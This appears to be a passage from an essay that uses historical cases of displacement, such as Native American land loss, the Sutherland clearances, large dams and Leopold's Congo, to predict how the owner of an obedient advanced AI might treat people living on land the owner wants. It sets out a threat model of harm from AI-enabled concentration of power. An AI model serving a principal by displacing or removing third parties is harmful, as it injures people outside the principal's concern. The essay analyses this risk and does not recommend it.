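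Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter*, argue that such rankings are of little use to conservationists and may mislead policymakers. The rankings are more useful for distinguishing the motives behind the harm. A farmer clears a forest for the land and has no interest in the animals on it, whereas a whaler wants the whale itself. The owner of an advanced AI might well want the land under a village but would have hardly any use for the villagers' bodies.

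Livestock farming occupies over a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. Only 23% of land outside Antarctica remains relatively undisturbed, and about a million species face extinction, according to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* A little over 900 extinctions have been documented since 1500, so people have so far mostly made wild species scarcer without wiping them out.

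*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute reports that wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while humans and domesticated mammals weigh about 1,100 million. Whaling and other hunting caused part of the decline.

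Some species have survived in large numbers because they are useful to humans. Cattle make up 38% of the total weight of all mammals, humans 36% and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data. But farmers decide how many cattle there are, where they live and when they die. A person kept alive on the same terms would have little else that people usually want.

Horses lost their usefulness within a lifetime. The US Department of Agriculture counted more than 26 million horses and mules on American farms in the late 1910s and only about 3 million in 1960. Owners mostly bred fewer, but they also sold many to slaughterhouses. The American Horse Council now estimates that there are 6 to 7 million horses in the country, most of them kept for riding, racing and company. This estimate is not strictly comparable with the farm counts, but affection for horses and a richer population seem to have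 brought back some, though far from all, of the horses that tractors replaced.

Affection has also helped Russell's gorillas. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from about 620 in 1989 to just over 1,000 now. Guards and vets look after them, and foreign tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 each to spend an hour near them. But the gorillas' protectors overlooked the Batwa, who had lived by hunting and gathering in two of the gorillas' forests. Uganda evicted the Batwa when it turned those forests into national parks in 1991.

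### How much land concern has secured

The world has set aside far more land for nature as it has grown richer. The United Nations' *Protected Planet Report 2024* puts the protected share at 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the sea. Wealth is only part of the explanation, since Bhutan protects about half of its land, a much larger share than most rich countries do.

That 17.6% is far more than the billionth of long-run resources that Greenblatt thought might keep the Earth intact, and people gave it up for creatures that cannot vote, pay or retaliate. This is good evidence that slight concern can lead people to give up a lot. But the figure can also support the opposite conclusion, because governments have tended to protect land that nobody badly wanted. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, looked at 147 countries and found that most had placed their protected areas disproportionately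 on high, steep ground far from roads and cities.

So people seem to set aside a lot of land out of concern for others where the land has few competing uses, and much less where farmers or builders want it. Third parties mostly live on flat land with water and good transport, where a mine or data centre would also be easiest to run. Even Russell, who expects great benefits from advanced AI, thinks land and perhaps raw materials will become relatively more expensive.

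### Why people are not ants

Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks it matters much more than people realise that humans can talk to each other but not to ants. She lists nearly twenty services ants could perform, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or digging a tunnel for a new pipe under a garden, although writers often assume that humans don't trade with ants because ants have nothing worth buying. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5 a day, much less than a human cleaner charges. They would eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar.

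Nobody hires ants because nobody can explain the job to them or promise them sugar in return. Grace argues that both sides would gain if people could even just tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you", since poisoning a nest takes some effort. AI will be able to talk to people, so she expects its relationship with them to be quite different.

This applies even more strongly when a human controls the AI. The principal shares a language with at least some third parties, and the AI can translate for the rest. Third parties can explain what they need, offer to move, make promises and threaten to resist. Some may be the principal's relatives, share the principal's religion or support the same football team, whereas gorillas had no such ties to the first farmers.

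But communication makes a bargain possible without guaranteeing one. Horses and dogs understand many instructions, yet people use them without negotiating. Grace also accepts that AI will probably one day do everything people can do, whereas humans have never been able to do everything ants can. A third party might then have nothing to trade except land and a promise not to cause trouble.

The bargain Grace proposes for the ants is also rather grim, because "Go over there" is an order to leave. An engineer who could give that order would still get the valley without having to drown the anthill. Language therefore makes killing less likely mainly by making displacement easier, and how displaced people fare depends on what they find where they go.

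### When people wanted other people's land

The United States could talk to Native Americans, and it ratified more than 370 treaties with them between 1778 and 1871, but it later broke many of them. In a 2021 study in *Science*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared the historical lands of several hundred tribes with what they hold today and found a 98.9% reduction in area. About 42% of the tribes had no recognised land left. The land the others now hold is hotter and drier than what they lost, and less likely to have oil or gas underneath.

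Settlers and state governments wanted Cherokee land for farms, cotton plantations and gold mines. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over the Cherokee. Six years later, federal troops forced about 16,000 of them to move west anyway. A common estimate is that 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey. The government's aim was to displace the Cherokee, and it accepted deaths on that scale as a by-product.

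Much of Native Americans' later loss of land looked more like ordinary business. From 1887, Congress divided tribal land into private plots and sold the "surplus" to settlers. Many Native Americans who received plots then sold them or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934, Native American holdings had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million. People given a tradable entitlement to energy could lose it in the same way.

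In California, settlers and soldiers deliberately killed Native people. In *An American Genocide*, Benjamin Madley (2016) estimates that they killed about 9,500 to 16,000 Native Californians from 1846 to 1873, mostly after the discovery of gold. Disease, hunger and forced labour caused many of the other deaths, and the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000. The state paid for militia campaigns, and its law barred courts from convicting a white person on a Native American's testimony.

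One difference from Georgia was geography. In 1851, three federal commissioners wrote that there was "no farther west" to which anyone could remove the tribes, and that this left a choice between "extermination or domestication". They negotiated 18 treaties to set land aside, but the Senate refused to ratify them. Racial hatred and fear also drove the killing, so the lack of places to send people doesn't fully explain it.

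Landlords in the Scottish Highlands could remove their tenants without breaking any treaties, because they owned the land. Highland chiefs had once wanted many tenants because tenants could fight for them. The British government destroyed the clans' military power after 1746, and sheep farmers then offered far higher rents than the tenants could. On the largest estate, in Sutherland, the Countess of Sutherland and her husband cleared the people from whole inland valleys between about 1807 and 1821. Estimates of how many they moved range from about 6,000 to 15,000.

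The couple thought they were improving their tenants' lives. They offered the tenants small plots on the coast, built harbours and villages, and expected people who had raised cattle all their lives to take up fishing. Many of the plots were too poor to live on. The estate's agents burned houses so that the occupants could not come back, and a court acquitted one agent, Patrick Sellar, of causing a death this way. Sutherland is perhaps the closest case here to a decent but inattentive principal with a plan and obedient staff.

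Governments have also built many dams like the one in Hawking's example in valleys where people lived. The World Commission on Dams estimated in *Dams and Development* (2000) that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. China's Three Gorges Dam displaced more than a million. Planners wanted electricity, irrigation and flood control, often for the benefit of far more people than they moved. The commission found that many displaced people received little or no compensation. Minorities bore much of the burden. By widely cited estimates, tribal peoples make up about 8% of India's population but at least 40% of the people displaced by its dams.

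Dam planners have generally moved people out before filling a reservoir, which they wouldn't do for ants. In one exception, in the early 1980s, during Guatemala's civil war, soldiers and militiamen killed more than 400 people from Río Negro, a village that had refused to make way for the Chixoy Dam.

### When rulers wanted labour

King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 and never visited it. He wanted rubber, which came from wild vines scattered through the forest, and only the Congolese could gather enough of it. His soldiers held women hostage until the men of their village delivered a quota, and shot people in villages that refused.

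*King Leopold's Ghost* (Hochschild, 1998) estimates that the Congo's population fell by about ten million, or half, through killing, hunger, disease and a drop in births. Nobody took a census until the 1920s, so the true figure could be very different. The book also cites an estimate that Leopold's profits came to about $1.1 billion in 1990s dollars. That is $110 for each person lost, or $1,100 if the population fell by only a tenth as much. Either figure implies that Leopold placed almost no weight on these people's lives.

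Economic models of predation predict that a ruler who depends on workers has a selfish reason to keep them alive. But Leopold expected new rubber plantations in other countries to undercut wild rubber within years, so he tried to get as much wild rubber as possible before then.

An owner of advanced AI would have machines to do the work, so the Congo is a poor guide to the future in that respect. But the need for labour, which protected workers in other places, would be gone too. Some Highland landlords went from wanting labour to wanting land within a generation, and they treated their tenants differently as a result. On the western coasts and islands, tenants gathered and burned seaweed to make kelp, an ash used in soap and glass. While kelp sold well, landlords supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the price collapsed in the 1820s, several evicted tenants or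 paid for their passage to Canada.

The landlords trapped people when people were profitable and got rid of them when they weren't, though the landlords had not become crueller. Advanced AI could put most third parties in the position of the people who were no longer profitable.

### Whether richer and safer rulers would do better

Herd thinks all such history is only "tangential evidence" about how a person with a loyal superintelligence would behave. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he attributes the abuses in the Congo to the rubber trade and the destruction of Native American societies to the demand for land, and expects such motives to disappear. Past rulers were poor, insecure and badly informed compared with someone who has a loyal superintelligence. Herd estimates that under dictatorships, famines caused by bad management killed at least ten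 times as many people as malice did.

Better information could have prevented some past harms. The Sutherlands might have dropped their fishing scheme if an honest adviser had told them how little the coastal plots would grow, and competent planning would have prevented many famines. But better information would not have changed much in the Congo, where Leopold had detailed reports of the killings for years and spent money discrediting the people who published them.

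Poverty and fear explain less about these evictions. The Countess of Sutherland's husband was among the richest men in Britain, and he was in no physical danger from rivals if his rents stayed low. Some of the governments that built large dams were secure democracies with censuses and engineers. They took the valleys because those were still the best places for dams, however rich the country had become. Wealth would have protected the residents only if it had given the builders an equally good site elsewhere.

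The owner Herd describes might eventually have a galaxy's worth of alternatives to displacing any village. But in the first years of a fast industrial expansion, before factories in space are ready, the owner would be more like the dam builders. History is therefore most relevant to these early years, when third parties would be in the greatest danger, and least relevant to the distant future that Herd mainly writes about.

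As people get richer, they seem to treat those they have displaced better, which supports Herd, but the improvement often comes too late. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had seized in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

### What the comparisons predict

| Comparison | Crowding out | Displacement | Removal |
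|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas, ants and other wild animals | Very common, mainly through farming | Very common, except on land with few other uses | Common as a by-product, because nobody can tell them to move |
| Cattle | Little while they are useful | The owner decides where they live | Likely if something better replaces them |
| Horses | Severe once machines do their work more cheaply | Not a separate harm, since they never held land | Most of the population disappears, and affection saves some |
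| People whose land others wanted | Common, through rents, debts and sales | The usual result | Less common, but it happens when people resist or have nowhere to go |
| People whose labour others wanted | Limited by the need to keep workers alive | Rulers often stop them from leaving | Possible on a huge scale if the ruler is in a hurry |

Cases in which people took other people's land are the best comparison for an obedient AI. The AI's principal would be a person who could talk to the people in the way, would probably prefer not to kill them, and would want their land more than their labor. In most of these cases, people survived but lost their land, and they usually ended up poorer. If AI follows the same pattern, third parties who live on valuable land and have weak legal rights to it are likely to be crowded out or displaced.

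The animal comparisons probably overstate the risk that people would be removed and understate how long they could live under someone else's control. The comparisons are a better guide to what happens to people nobody is thinking about. A principal who checked what happened to every village would behave less like the farmers who cleared the forests, even with the same machines.

Displacement has usually spared lives because people could be sent somewhere else, even if it was worse. Tenants evicted in Sutherland were moved to the coast, and Native people in Georgia were sent beyond the Mississippi. An industry that doubled every year would quickly use up such places. If solar panels had to cover nearly half the planet, or waste heat made whole regions unlivable, third parties would, like the Native Californians, have few places left to go. The principal would then have to stop building, find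 them room in shelters or let them die.
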